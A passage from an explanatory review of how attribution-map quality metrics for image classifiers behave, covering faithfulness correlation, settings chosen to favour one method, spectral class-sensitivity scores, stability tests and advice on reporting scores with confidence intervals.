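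Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates their summed scores with the change in the output. When it ranks three estimators on single pictures, no more than a third of the ranks stay the same, which is the share expected from random shuffling. The box test also relies on correlations, but it averages over 1,000 pictures, so its results should be steadier.

No metric scores close to 1, partly because of the formula. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value averages about 0.5, so a metric with only random fluctuations would reach about 0.875 even if the other three numbers were perfect. This makes pixel-flipping's score of 0.70 better than it looks.

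The expectations about strong noise don't suit every metric. Random Logit compares a network's maps for two classes, and there is no reason why damaging the network should make those maps more alike. Its scores got worse only about half the time, but this doesn't count against the metric.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* used MetaQuantus to test ten metrics on three collections of remote-sensing images, with five estimators. Metrics based on randomisation, including Random Logit, were more stable than those for correctness and compactness. Robustness metrics, which measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, were also more stable than those for correctness and compactness.

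The paper traces many of the problems to classes such as farmland and forest that cover much of an image. Covering part of a field with a black patch raised the network's certainty of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. When the researchers removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, the certainty was still 0.98 after 10% and 0.64 after 50%. The network could still recognize the class from the remaining farmland, so even a correct map would get a poor MIF curve.

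Compactness scores can also depend on object size. For an image almost entirely covered by forest, a map that marked all the forest had a Gini index of 0.08, while one that marked a small area had 0.47. The paper describes the second map as misleading. A correct map can therefore score better on both correctness and compactness when the object is small. Correlating the two scores image by image could show a relation caused by differences in object size rather than by the estimator.

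### Choosing settings to favour a method

Researchers can also change a ranking by choosing a metric's settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that favour a chosen estimator. They used the area under the MIF curve, where lower is better, and considered 18 combinations of common settings: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three kinds of replacement (two types of noise and a blur), and scores with or without normalisation.

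They compared LRP, Saliency (a map of the plain gradient) and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These are the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
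| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |

Researchers can make each method come first by choosing settings that would not look suspicious in a paper. On ImageNet, however, Saliency stayed first whichever method the researchers tried to favour, and they concluded that there was less room for manipulation.

Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the estimators under every setting and averages the ranks. On ImageNet, Saliency comes last with 0.41, behind KernelSHAP with 0.33 and LRP with 0.26, where 0 would mean first under every setting. Another method must therefore rank above Saliency under some of the 18 settings, so ImageNet also has a ranking with a different winner. The search may have missed it because it maximises the gap between one method's score and the sum of the others rather than checking which method ranks first.

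The published averages need some caution. LRP's average rank of 0.26 has a standard deviation of 0.00, which is hard to explain when each individual rank can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67. Averaging over settings is still a good idea, but it multiplies the computation and requires choosing which settings to include. The average rank also depends on which other estimators are in the comparison.

Wickstrøm and colleagues manipulated only the MIF order. The difference between the LIF and MIF curves is probably harder to manipulate, because it gave much more stable rankings in the tests by Blücher and colleagues.

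Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a threshold. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), this choice can reverse rankings when measuring how well a map overlaps a marked region. The paper proposes averaging over all thresholds, which would also help when measuring compactness.

### Clean maps that hide the class

Tuning an estimator for correctness and compactness can lower its class sensitivity. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), Maess, Montavon and colleagues study this using the maps of all classes for one image. They divide each map by its sum, make the maps the columns of a matrix, and compute its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along independent directions.

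If every singular value except σ₁ is zero, the maps of all classes are the same up to scale. A large σ₁ means that the explanation can amplify noise. From this they define

stability = 1 / σ₁

sensitivity = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and multiply the two to get a combined score. Four pairs of two-pixel maps show how the definitions behave:

| Maps for the two classes | σ₁, σ₂ | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
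|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Identical and concentrated: (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.41, 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Nearly identical and spread out: (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 1, 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearly opposite: (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 3, 1 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 1.05 |

The sensitivity value alone isn't enough to detect a class-blind estimator, because it is the same for the separate maps and the identical concentrated ones. It equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it also rises when maps concentrate on few pixels. The combined score differs between those two pairs, but it is low and almost the same for nearly opposite maps and identical ones. An estimator that correctly shows one class's evidence as counter-evidence for the other would therefore get a low score.

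The experiments are more useful than the score. Maess and colleagues varied LRP's γ parameter, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. As γ grows, the rule approaches the z⁺-rule, whose maps converge on one pattern for all classes. On a VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet pictures, raising γ removed noise from the maps but made them less class-specific.

The combined score was best at γ = 0.04. Pixel-flipping (limited to the first 5% of pixels) and entropy were both best at γ = 0.3, where Maess and colleagues describe the maps as low in sensitivity. Tuning LRP for correctness and compactness would therefore have selected maps that separate the classes poorly. On a small network for handwritten digits, the best values were closer together, at 0.04 for the combined score, 0.07 for pixel-flipping and 0.10 for entropy. This evidence is limited, but it gives a practical reason to measure class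 sensitivity separately.

### Larger comparisons

Testing more estimators and metrics has not produced an agreed ranking. According to *Position* (2026), Klein and colleagues tested 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations for their LATEC benchmark and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. The paper also cites a study by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight methods varied markedly with the network, dataset and settings.

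*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) addresses this by using the same settings throughout its comparison of vision transformers and convolutional networks. This makes results within the study comparable, but the chest X-ray example shows that a fixed setting can still favour one estimator.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared four estimators on four networks and about 70,000 images. They rotated, shifted or compressed each image, changed its brightness or added noise, and measured how much the attribution map changed when the predicted class stayed the same. Grad-CAM was the most stable.

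However, they compared the maps position by position, so a correct map that follows a shifted object scores lower. On a ResNet-50, each Grad-CAM cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so their 20-pixel shift may affect Grad-CAM's map less than a finer one. They also stress that a stable map can be wrong. A class-blind map can be stable too, so stability can't replace any of the three criteria.

### How to report the three scores

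Researchers should report the three scores separately, because an average can let compactness outweigh the other two. If we average each estimator's ranks for fidelity, wrong-class difference and compactness on the two-object set, Input × Gradient gets 5.0 and Grad-CAM gets 5.5, where lower is better. Yet Grad-CAM does better on both fidelity and wrong-class difference. Its fidelity area is larger by 204 and its wrong-class difference by 248.

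Each comparison between two estimators also needs a 95% confidence interval. To compute it, researchers can draw 1,000 pictures with replacement from the 1,000 in the set, recompute the difference between the two estimators, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. This would show whether the 11-point difference between plain CDAM and Grad-CAM on the two-object set could plausibly be due to the choice of pictures. The interval covers only that source of variation, so researchers should also report how the ranking changes with the blur and the compactness threshold.

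Two baselines would make the scores easier to interpret. A random map shows what score is possible without any information about the network, which matters most for compactness, where noise can score well. A class-blind map, such as the attention map, shows how much fidelity is possible without the target class. On the random set, only relevance propagation and Smooth CDAM have a larger fidelity area than the attention map.

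Each score should come with the image set used, the number of labelled objects per picture and the share of the picture that the target covers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before interpreting a disagreement between them. The 2024 comparison mixes pixel-level maps with patch-level ones, so it doesn't fully meet this condition.
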